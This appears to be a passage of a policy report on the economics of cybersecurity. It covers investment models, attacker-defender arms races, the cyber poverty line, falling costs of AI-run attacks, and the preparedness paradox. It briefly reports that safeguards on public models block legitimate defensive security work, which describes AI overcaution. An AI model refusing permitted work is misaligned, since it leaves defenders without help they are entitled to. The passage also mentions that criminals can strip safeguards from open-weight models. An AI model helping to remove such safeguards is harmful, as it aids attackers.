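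The result looks too extreme to be a forecast. It assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. In practice, a firm can detect early attempts and block later ones. But the example shows why a modest fall in attack costs could abruptly change a firm's best strategy, and why the firm would then want a way to limit the damage once attackers are in.

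Faster repair is one such way. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let a defender pay for two things: finding flaws before the attacker does, and closing a breach quickly once it has happened. The attacker earns money for as long as the breach stays open, so quick repair makes searching for flaws less profitable. The attacker gives up when

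discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of search effort.

If the cost of search halves, the product on the left has to double, and the defender can double either rate or raise both. Majumdar and Chavan solved the model for a range of attack costs. At the lowest attack cost they tried, deterrence was too expensive, and the best plan put all the extra money into repair. Expected time under compromise was about 60% lower, and total cost almost 40% lower, than when the defender could pay only for discovery. At twice that attack cost, the chance of a breach was 58% whether or not the defender could pay for faster repair, but having that option cut the damage by more than half because breaches ended sooner.

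These percentages come from parameters that Majumdar and Chavan chose for illustration. The model also measures the defender's loss per unit of time, which works for a hospital whose systems are down but poorly for stolen medical records, because the records stay stolen after the breach is closed.

### An arms race with AI on both sides

Ebel and Mitra's attacker can make more attempts but can't make the firm's defences work less well. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that possibility. The attacker buys an amount a of AI and the defender buys an amount d. If q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, the chance afterwards is

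q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)].

Here h(a) is amplification, which starts at 1 and grows as the attacker's AI makes every attack more potent. δ(a) is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which shrinks as the attacker learns to evade it. Bono calls this decline erosion. The last term, s, measures how much useful evidence of attacks the defender can collect and process.

Suppose q₀ is 20% and the defender has bought enough AI to make δ(a)ds equal to 4. The chance of a breach is then 4.8%. If the attacker's AI doubles the potency of attacks, the chance rises to 9.1%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defences, the chance rises to 14.3%. This erosion harms only a defender who has bought defences.

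Bono compares the two sides with an arms race ratio, R. It is the rise in breach probability from one more unit of the attacker's AI, divided by the fall from one more unit of the defender's. Before either side has invested,

R₀ = h′(0) / (δ₀s),

where h′(0) is the potency that the first unit of AI adds to attacks and δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of defensive AI. A value below 1 favours the defender. The ratio rises as the defender invests, because an attacker gains more from learning to evade a defence that does a lot of work. An early advantage can therefore shrink through the defender's own spending. It doesn't follow that the defender should hold back, since each unit may still be worth its price. The ratio says nothing about prices: it compares units of AI deployed, not dollars.

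Most firms have many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops, cloud accounts and suppliers' connections. If a security team of fixed size divides its attention equally among N of them, each gets 1/N of it. Evidence from one surface can still help on another, as when a suspicious email explains an odd login an hour later. Let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how far this happens. The ratio becomes

R₀ = h′(0)N / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)]).

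For a firm with a ratio of 0.25 on a single surface, the formula gives:

| Attack surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

If the firm doesn't correlate its signals, it loses the defender's advantage somewhere between one surface and five. With full correlation, the number of surfaces doesn't matter, and even a γ of 0.25 keeps this firm's ratio below 1 however many surfaces it adds. These results are the basis for Bono's claim that connecting the evidence can matter more than buying stronger tools.

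The claim assumes that attention is fixed. If software can process evidence from each new surface at little extra cost, extra surfaces do less harm. Bono also takes γ as given and doesn't include the cost of raising it, so a firm can't use the model to decide how much to spend on it. Attackers can also adapt. An attacker with a lot to gain may switch to a simpler attack that leaves fewer traces, and one who enters through a trusted supplier, as in the SolarWinds case, shows up in the signals only after getting in.

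### Defences that send attackers elsewhere

A firm's security spending can also hurt its neighbours. Suppose two banks would each lose $1 million in an attack, and one criminal gang has time to attack only one of them. A bank can spend $100,000 on a visible defence that makes it the less attractive target but wouldn't stop a determined attack. If neither bank buys it, each has an expected loss of $500,000. If only one buys it, that bank pays $100,000 and the other loses $1 million. Each bank is therefore better off buying the defence whatever the other does. Once both have bought it, they are equally attractive again, so each still has an expected loss of $500,000 and has also spent $100,000.

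A firm's security can also divert attackers to other firms, which is the reverse of the problem of linked firms, where one firm's security protects the other. Bono generalises this to an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected value, which may be a well-defended bank rather than a poorly defended shop. Every defender then has a reason to spend too much on its own protection to push the attacker towards someone else.

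Daron Acemoglu, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar showed in 2016 that firms in a network may invest too little or too much in security, and that the usual underinvestment can turn into overinvestment when attackers choose their targets. Bono builds on their work but disputes their assumption that a firm's defences work as well against an infection from a neighbour as against a direct attack. A malicious update from a trusted supplier, for example, passes straight through those defences. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, added diversion and shared defences to the Gordon-Loeb model, and used legal cases to judge how large the effects on others are and how much of them firms already pay for.

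Hidden defences, by contrast, also protect people who don't have them. Lojack is a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so thieves can't avoid the protected cars. In a 1998 study, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available. Owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so the market provided too few.

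Offline backups resemble the hidden transmitter. A ransomware gang usually can't tell in advance which victims have good ones, so every firm that keeps them makes ransomware a little less profitable. A strong login page is closer to a visible car alarm, which attackers can see and avoid. Diversion also requires attackers to be short of time or money. If AI let the gang in the example attack both banks, a defence that only made one of them look less attractive would be worthless, and neither bank would buy it. Cheaper attacks may therefore reduce wasteful spending on diversion while increasing the harm it was meant to avoid. But AI tools that scan thousands of networks for weak spots make defences more visible, which makes diversion easier.

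### Shared threat signals

Bono's second claim is that firms spend too little on working together to detect attacks. A firm has good reason to pay for connecting the evidence from its own email and cloud accounts, but it can't see whether the same group tried the same trick on forty other companies last week. Only pooled signals from many organisations reveal such a campaign, and a firm that contributes its signals helps everyone in the pool while keeping only a small share of the benefit. Cross-company detection is therefore a public good, and firms have an incentive to rely on others' contributions instead of making their own.

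Together, the two claims mean that society could get more security for the same money by shifting some spending from private defences to shared detection. Bono argues for the second claim by analogy with the single-firm model and doesn't derive it. The paper also doesn't work out an equilibrium with many defenders, which would show both effects at once and how large they are. Vendors that sell warnings to subscribers already solve part of the problem, since one vendor can collect signals from thousands of customers' networks. But firms that can't afford a vendor are the most likely to go without warnings, and rival vendors have little reason to share what they know.

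### Using less AI as a form of defence

A firm can lower its risk by deploying less AI of its own, since an AI agent with wide access to company systems is also useful to whoever takes it over. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses its AI deployment and its security spending together. More capable AI raises productivity, but in Choi's setting firms get the benefit by giving it more data and more authority to act, so a breach does more damage. Let θ be the AI's capability, μ the firm's readiness to use it and λ the severity of a breach. When λθ exceeds 1, the best level of deployment is

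θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

With λ and μ both at 4, the firm's best level of deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 2 at a capability of 9. Choi calls the initial fall, where better AI leads the firm to use less of it, the deployment paradox. It occurs only when the loss is severe (λ above 1), and it disappears if the firm can limit what each system can reach. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. This is consistent with the assumption that access grows with capability, but doesn't show that it does.

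A firm that ignores the harm a breach does to outsiders counts only part of the damage, so it will deploy AI more widely than is best for society. This would not be clear from its security budget alone, because the firm could spend a sensible amount on protecting its AI systems and still have too many of them with too much access.

### The missing measurements

The most important unknown is how much risk a dollar of security removes. The table below uses the first example again, with v at 20% and equal harm to outsiders, and varies only α.

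| α | Best spending for the firm | Breach probability that remains | Gap to best spending for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | $0 | 20% | $828,000 |
| 0.000002 | $500,000 | 10% | $414,000 |
| 0.00001 | $347,000 | 4.5% | $185,000 |
| 0.0001 | $131,000 | 1.4% | $59,000 |

The gap differs by a factor of 14 between the first row and the last. A regulator who got α wrong could therefore demand far too much spending or far too little. The regulator also couldn't infer α from the firm's own budget, since spending of $347,000 could fit either a high α or a low one.

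Nobody has a reliable way to find α for a given firm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a restatement of the Gordon-Loeb model for managers, offers "no absolute procedure" for estimating it. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions matches any real system. Gordon and Loeb derived their results without data, as lecture slides in Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models* note. According to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), tests in several settings have at least partially confirmed the model, but showing that firms behave roughly as predicted doesn't give a particular hospital its α.

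The newer models need even more inputs. Bono gives no measured values for amplification, erosion or the correlation of signals, and nobody knows what share of attackers a visible defence diverts to other targets and what share it stops. The harm to outsiders is also unmeasured for most kinds of breach. Attack costs are easier to observe, because a tester can run an attack and total what it cost.

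Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that come in bursts, where each attack makes another more likely for a while. They find that a firm does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by following a fixed plan. They suspect that breaches also cost more during a burst, but they left this out of the model because they had too little public data on losses.

Insurers hold some of the missing records, since they see both the defences and the claims of many firms. But simply comparing the two could make good defences look useless, because firms that expect to be attacked spend more on security and also suffer more attacks.

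## Organisations too poor to defend themselves

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm spends the amount on security that is best for it, but many organisations can't afford to. If the firm in the first worked example had only $100,000 to spend instead of $347,000, its chance of a breach would be 10% instead of 4.5%. Spending the other $247,000 would reduce its expected losses by about $553,000, so it would be worthwhile even without counting any benefit to outsiders. A small hospital in that position underspends because it lacks the money, not because it is free-riding.

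The security analyst Wendy Nather named the problem in 2011. The cyber poverty line, which Nather called the security poverty line, is the level of money, skill and influence below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. Levy, in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, an essay for the security company Sophos, lists Nather's four parts:

- Money pays for tools, staff and services. A retailer with thin margins can't spend what a bank spends.
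- Expertise means having people who can choose the tools, set them up and run them.
- Capability is control over one's own systems. An office that doesn't run its own network can't secure it.
- Influence is the power to make suppliers, partners and senior managers change what they do.

Capability also depends on an industry's habits. TechSmart (2022) reports Nather's example of hotels, which won't adopt any security measure that disrupts a guest's stay. Fixing one part alone may achieve little. Levy points out that an organisation with money but no expertise ends up with unused tools. Large organisations can fall below the line too. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 US Senate report that found severe underinvestment in cybersecurity at eight federal agencies.

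Nather never gave a figure for the line, and experts disagree about where it lies. The British education technology body Jisc reports, in a summary of one of Nather's talks, that security experts who had to name the minimum set of tools listed between four and 31.

### How many organisations fall short

The best recent comparison across countries is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which draws on a survey of 804 business leaders in 92 countries, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*. Small organisations (by revenue) were twice as likely as large ones to call their cyber resilience insufficient. Among non-governmental organisations, 37% called theirs insufficient, compared with 23% of public bodies and 11% of private firms. A lack of skills was a leading obstacle for 46% of small organisations and 29%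 of large ones. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 65% of organisations lacked the people and skills to meet their security goals, as did 63% in sub-Saharan Africa.

These figures probably understate the problem. Of the 804 leaders, 316 were chief information security officers, and Levy estimates that only about one business in 10,000 employs one. The survey therefore barely reaches the poorest organisations. Organisations without a security expert may also overrate themselves, because nobody on staff can see what is missing.

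*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in the past year. But two-factor authentication is often free, so some of the 60% that didn't use it could probably have afforded it and chose not to. Murphy and Stone suggest that many such firms expect attackers to ignore them. Warning those firms or regulating them would help more than subsidising them.

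Public services have similar weaknesses. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected did not fully comply with legal security requirements. Herr and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 75% of the healthcare industry was below the security poverty line in 2017, though that figure is now old.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that small organisations also make up much of the critical infrastructure sectors. They can also give attackers a way into larger organisations. Attackers reached the cash registers of the US retailer Target through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor. Where security is a weakest-link good, a company like Target has a reason to help pay for its contractors' defences.

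### When a small target becomes worth attacking

Many poorly defended organisations have never suffered a serious attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains this by looking at the attacker's accounts. An attacker who wants money will attack only if the average gain exceeds the cost:

pG > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. The smallest gain worth pursuing is therefore C/p. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and each costs $2,000, the attacker needs a prize of at least $40,000. If AI cuts the cost to $20, a prize of $400 is enough, and a village school becomes a possible target.

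Herley insists that C must include the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money, and the second cost can be large. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices. Suppose that collecting the money costs the attacker $5,000 for each success. The smallest worthwhile gain then falls much less:

| Cost per attempt | Smallest gain, no collection cost | Smallest gain, $5,000 collection cost |
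|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| $200 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| $20 | $400 | $5,400 |

Ransomware makes it cheaper for attackers to collect money because the victim pays them directly. Herley notes that it works best against people without good backups, and many organisations below the poverty line lack them.

Finding victims is the other difficulty. Herley separates attacks that need fresh effort for each victim from scalable attacks, such as spam, where doubling the number of victims adds little cost. Spam reaches everyone but is easy to notice and block. A tailored attack works better, but the attacker has to choose targets well. An earlier paper by Herley, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that such attackers need victims of above-average value whom they can recognise from outside.

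When attempts are cheaper, an attacker can profit from less accurate targeting. Suppose that one organisation in 10,000 is a profitable victim worth $40,000, and that the attacker picks targets using clues such as size and industry. Let tp be the share of profitable victims that these clues correctly pick out, and fp the share of other organisations they pick out by mistake. Roughly tp/fp out of every 10,000 attacks then succeed. At $2,000 an attempt, the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even, so tp/fp must be at least 500. At $20, one success in 2,000 is enough, so tp/fp needs to be only 5. Herley calculates a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms, a test that doctors have refined for decades. Clues that accurate would make attacks profitable at $20 an attempt, but not at $2,000.

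AI may also make it cheaper to tailor attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that agents will be able to read through a victim's files and adapt each attack to what they find, making customised attacks possible at scale. Murphy and Stone add that a shortage of skilled criminals and the fear of arrest have also limited attacks. They expect AI to weaken both limits, since it can coach beginners and make attacks harder to trace to the people responsible.

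Attacks that earn little for the attacker can still cause victims large losses. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack brought in about $250,000 in payments and caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, according to Murphy and Stone. The attackers' motive is unclear, so it may not have been an ordinary crime for profit. But a gang that collects $400 from a clinic may also force it to cancel days of appointments.

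### What AI-run attacks cost

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional testers look for security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of their own agent cost $18 an hour and did better than half of the professionals, who usually cost about $60 an hour. Another version did better than nine of the ten, but cost about as much as a professional. The agents also reported more false flaws than the professionals did, and 45% of the cheaper version's reports were wrong.

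A test by the security companies Wiz and Irregular found a far larger saving. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reports that AI agents solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real attacks, at a computing cost of under $50 each. Similar work by human researchers would typically cost close to $100,000. In more realistic conditions, the agents did worse and their costs doubled.

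The first study implies that AI makes attacks about three times cheaper, and the second implies about 2,000 times. But Lin and colleagues compared hourly rates, while Wiz and Irregular compared a computing bill with what companies pay people to find flaws. Neither measured Herley's full C, because the testers already had a target and didn't need to turn access into money. The fall from $2,000 to $20 in the example above is plausible for the technical part of an attack, but the total cost to a criminal has probably fallen by less.

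### Who gets the best defensive models

The same models can help defenders who have access to them. In *Who Pays?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Surnow worries that small and foreign firms will lack that access. Anthropic's Mythos model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but for its first two months only about 50 critical-infrastructure organisations could use it. Anthropic then widened access to about 200, most of them large multinationals. Surnow doubts that small firms could afford the computing and staff to use such a model even if they had access, and notes that the White House tried to keep Mythos from foreign firms.

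Restricting access did not necessarily hurt small organisations. If a large software company finds and fixes a flaw in its product, every customer can install the patch. But attackers can study the patch too. According to Surnow's figures, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A business that takes two weeks to install updates is exposed for most of that time.

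The restrictions also became much less effective within months. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) follows tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. By July, four publicly released models had completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. One open-weight model had also completed it, in one of ten. Small organisations can now buy models that match the early Mythos on this test. However, security researchers complain that the safeguards on public models block legitimate defensive work, so these organisations may not be able to use the models fully. Criminals can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

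### What grants and shared services can reach

The largest US effort to help poor public bodies was a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, which Herr and colleagues put at $1 billion over four years. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so an equal split would have given each about $2,800 a year. About 70 would have had to pool their shares to hire one specialist at $200,000. States also had to contribute their own money, and their required share rose from 10% in the first year to 40% in the fourth, which made the grants hardest to use where budgets were tightest. The programme's legal authority lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026, so towns could buy equipment with the money but couldn't safely rely on it to hire staff.

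Shared services make better use of small sums because one team can watch many networks. The nonprofit-run Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) for years gave state and local governments free threat warnings and help with incidents. In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut about $10 million from the centre's funding, and on 30 September it ended the funding agreement. The centre now charges for membership, while CISA offers governments its own free tools and advice. Fees keep the centre running, but the governments that need it most are the most likely to drop out. The remaining members then also lose any warnings those governments would have contributed.

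Herr and colleagues recommend federal subsidies for basic managed services, such as email filtering and control of user accounts. These services provide some of the expertise that a cash grant does not. Surnow proposes a version for advanced AI, in which the developer or a trusted third party scans a customer's network without giving the customer the model. Neither proposal includes a cost estimate.

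Volunteers fill some of the gap. The World Economic Forum describes CyberPeace Builders, which matches skilled volunteers with non-governmental organisations, but warns that no single scheme can meet global demand. Volunteers are also better suited to yearly security checks than to responding to emergencies in the middle of the night.

### Free scanning and safer defaults

AI companies have started to scan some software for free. *Cyber Poverty Line*, an anonymous wiki page, lists several offers of free scans for open-source projects, including one from OpenAI. Fixes to shared code are best-shot goods, so a single scan can help thousands of organisations that don't know it happened.

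Even a free scan of an organisation's own network is less useful if its staff don't have time to act on the results. Suppose a scan gives a school district 100 warnings, and each takes two hours to check. A part-time administrator with ten hours a week for security would need 20 weeks to check them all. If 45% of the warnings were false, as with the cheaper agent in the university test, nine of those weeks would be wasted.

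Safer defaults require the least work from customers. If a supplier turns on two-factor authentication and automatic updates for everyone, a school gets both without buying or configuring anything. Herr and colleagues want large technology vendors to provide the most secure version of their products at no extra charge, or to cover the cost for small firms. The supplier mainly loses the income it earned by selling security as an extra, and it may recover some of that through higher prices.

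Defaults also help small customers such as village schools, which can't demand better security from a supplier the way a multinational can. Suppliers therefore have little reason to change voluntarily, which is why some proposals would make them legally liable for insecure products. Even good defaults don't protect old equipment that no longer receives updates, and a hotel can still switch off security features that annoy its guests.

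### Could cheap AI defence help the poorest most?

Levy argues that AI could help these organisations defend themselves. A manufacturer with 200 employees and no security team can now buy a service that uses AI to sort alerts within seconds, supervised by human analysts. Sophos sells such services, so Levy has an interest in the claim, but the Gordon-Loeb example supports part of it. If AI made each dollar of security spending ten times as productive, the firm in the original example would cut its breach probability from 4.5% to 1.4%. A firm whose spending started out only a tenth as productive would cut its probability from 14% to 4.5%, a reduction about three times as large, while spending slightly less than before.

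That calculation gives both firms the same improvement, which is unlikely. The World Economic Forum found that larger companies use AI security tools more than smaller ones, and 54% of all respondents said limited knowledge and skills hindered adoption. Murphy and Stone expect AI defence to bring only limited relief to organisations below the poverty line. They cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that when attackers and defenders both spend more, defenders tend to gain at high levels of spending and attackers at low levels, where these organisations start.

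Price could become an obstacle too. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, defenders have to spend more on the search than attackers do. A small charity on its own would be outspent. But the supplier of widely used software can pay for one search on behalf of all its customers, so the charity is better off with standard, well-maintained products than with its own custom system.

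Some security failures have little to do with finding flaws. In 2017, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through an old application that its staff had missed when installing a patch. An AI scanner might well have found the application, but Equifax had not followed the advice it received after an audit years earlier to automate its patching and keep a full inventory of its systems.

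## Why governments are rewarded for relief more than for preparation

Organisations below the cyber poverty line need someone else to pay for part of their defence, and the government is the obvious candidate. But politicians then have to spend money preparing for disasters that haven't happened yet, and if the preparation works, voters may never see what the money achieved.

### The preparedness paradox

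When a government prepares successfully for a danger, most of the harm never occurs, so the preparation looks unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. The harm would have been the public's main evidence that the danger was real. Without it, people decide that the warnings were exaggerated, and support for the spending falls. If the government then cuts the programme, the danger comes back.

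A small calculation shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new kind of cyberattack seriously threatens hospitals. If the threat is serious, the chance of a disaster within five years is 90% without preparation and 10% with it. If the threat isn't serious, there will be no disaster either way. After five quiet years, the probability that the threat is serious is

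0.5Q / (0.5Q + 0.5),

where Q is the chance of five quiet years under a serious threat. If the hospitals did nothing, Q is 10% and the probability falls to 9%. If they prepared, Q is 90% and the probability falls only to 47%. The mistake is to conclude 9% when the hospitals did prepare. But 47% doesn't vindicate the preparation either. Quiet years after good preparation reveal little about whether anyone needed it, so people who doubted the threat from the start can reasonably go on doubting.

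The paradox should be weaker for harms that happen often. Fraud happens every day, so a regulator can compare losses before and after a new rule. An engineered pandemic might never happen even without defences, so its absence would be weak evidence that the defences worked.

People often call the preparedness paradox the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that term in 1981 for the fact that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For example, most babies with Down syndrome have younger mothers, although each older mother faces a higher risk. The preparedness paradox also differs from a self-defeating forecast, which leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah warns Nineveh of its destruction, the people mend their ways, and God spares the city. That story does not involve a preparedness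 paradox as long as the people of Nineveh understand why they survived.

### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. Firms and governments spent heavily on repairs in the late 1990s, and 1 January 2000 brought only minor faults. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with United Nations backing, put private spending at about $200 billion worldwide. The economist John Quiggin gives a figure of up to $500 billion for all spending, and argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted.

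Engineers did find serious faults caused by the year 2000 bug, and Thomas (2017) lists several that tests revealed. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system failed, and computers at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down the reactor. BP found a fault in all its offshore oil platforms and said this discovery justified its entire programme. About 10% of Visa's card machines, or 1.3 million, could not process the new dates. Thomas recalled in the Gulf Times that Visa asked banks to stop issuing cards that expired in 2000 and threatened them with fines until they had corrected their systems. Thomas had led Deloitte Consulting's international work on the bug and so had a professional stake in its importance, but these are specific faults in important systems.

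The opposing evidence comes from countries and small businesses that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians confined their repairs to critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, but neither country had serious trouble. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had warned that small businesses looked badly prepared. Quiggin notes that they too had few problems, which suggests that most could fix faults as they appeared.

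The Cooperation Center replied that late starters had done the same work more cheaply. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but better tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters also learned from others which power plants and lifts contained chips that needed attention. Quiggin answers that, in that case, Australia could also have waited and learned from others.

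That would have been good advice for one country but not for all. Repair tools are best-shot goods, and if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to borrow. Italy's low spending may therefore reflect successful free-riding more than a false alarm. The small firms are harder to explain this way, since a repair tool doesn't help a firm that never uses it, though some firms may have received corrected software from their suppliers.

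Nobody can test what would have happened in 2000 without the Y2K repairs, and comparing countries is a poor substitute. The countries that depended most on computers generally spent the most, so similar results across countries don't mean that the spending had no effect. Many failures also went unreported. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had heard about. Defenders of the spending can cite these faults as proof that the bug was everywhere, while sceptics can cite them as proof that it was easy to fix.

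Most plausibly, repairs to critical systems prevented real failures, while checking everything else in advance was often poor value. Quiggin also favoured vigorous repairs to critical systems.

The Year 2000 bug is a better example of how people judge preparation afterwards than of why governments fail to prepare. It had a fixed date and a known cause. President Clinton, who set up a national council on it in February 1998, would still be in office when the date arrived. Managers who recommended waiting risked blame and lawsuits if something broke, while those who overspent could credit their programme when nothing broke. Most AI harms have no such date, and attackers can change their methods after defenders have finished their repairs.

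### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on voters comes from US natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal disaster spending and damage in about 3,000 counties. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control and training for emergency services.

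Healy and Malhotra estimated

vote = county effect + year effect + β₁(damage) + β₂(relief) + β₃(preparedness) + β₄(previous vote) + error,

where "vote" is the share won by the president's party. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. Each spending variable is the logarithm of one plus dollars per person over the three years before the election.

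| Type of spending | Estimated coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | 0.35 to 0.45 | Yes |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | 0.52 | Yes |
| Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris | −0.05 | No |
| Preparedness | −0.11 to −0.14 | No |

Healy and Malhotra find that relief spending wins votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending has no measurable effect on its vote. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, they estimate that a 1% increase in relief over a four-year cycle (about $122 million) gained the party about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote.

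Preparedness did reduce damage. A 1% increase over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 per dollar. The benefits continue in later cycles, but Healy and Malhotra shrink them by a factor of about 1.48 per four-year cycle to allow for 4% interest and 6% wear a year. The total value of a dollar is then

7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15.

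The standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 estimate, even if every other assumption is right. States often add their own money to federal projects, so part of the saving is probably due to state spending. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would probably save less. Still, even $3 would be a good return. They estimate that another $1 per person, or $291 million, would have produced a net gain of about $4 billion in the 2000 election cycle.

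Healy and Malhotra's tests don't support the usual version of the claim that voters are short-sighted, although the title of their paper suggests that voters are. Voters rewarded relief about equally whether the tests included three years of spending or only the last year. They didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they didn't reward especially large projects either. Voters did reward money paid to individuals. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared projects, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally.

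### When voters do respond to prevention

Voters can also reward prevention indirectly, by punishing incumbents for damage. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra, 2010) found that the president's party lost votes because of tornado damage. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and also found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, but this effect was tiny compared with voters' reaction to how officials responded. A president who prevents damage therefore avoids some punishment, but can gain more by responding well.

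Voters sometimes support prevention directly. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. The share was 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the work would be elsewhere. Such support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named them as the top concern. The two questions differed, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it.

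Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, suggests that governments can make prevention visible without waiting for a disaster. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

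### Why elections favour relief

Preparation costs money now, while much of the benefit may come after the next election. Suppose a project costs C and will later save voters B. A politician has a chance r of still being in office when the saving arrives, and voters give credit for a share q of it. The project is politically worthwhile when

rqB > C.

Relief does well by this test because the money arrives before the election and the recipients know who sent it. For preparation, Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent saves $7.37 in the next election cycle. Even ignoring later savings, a politician with a 50% chance of re-election should invest if voters give credit for more than 27% of that amount. Delay alone therefore can't explain why politicians neglect projects this good, and voters must also be giving very little credit for the savings.

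Voters struggle to judge preparation because they can't observe how much harm it prevented. A flood with a 1% chance each year will strike in only about 4% of four-year terms. In the other 96%, a government that built a flood wall looks the same as one that didn't, except that it spent more. When a flood does come, voters see the damage that still occurred and have to imagine what the wall prevented. Similarly, when a hospital network survives an AI-assisted attack, even its managers may not know how far the attack would have spread without preparation.

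Changes of government also discourage preparation. If each new government has a 70% chance of continuing a programme, one that spans two elections has a 49% chance of surviving. Officials have less reason to start a programme if they expect a successor to cancel it. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact on 28 February 2001, the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

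Budget rules can favour relief even when voters are indifferent. A $10 million flood wall counts as spending in the year the government pays for it, and the budget never records the losses it prevents. Under an annual spending cap, the wall has to displace other spending. After a disaster, Congress can designate relief as emergency spending, which is usually exempt from such caps. A local government that expects this relief also has less reason to build the wall.

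### The cancellation of BRIC

In 2018 Congress tried to make prevention less dependent on yearly budget negotiations by setting aside money for it within the Disaster Relief Fund. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used this money to start a grant program, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), applicants asked for $15.7 billion over four rounds in which FEMA offered $4.8 billion.

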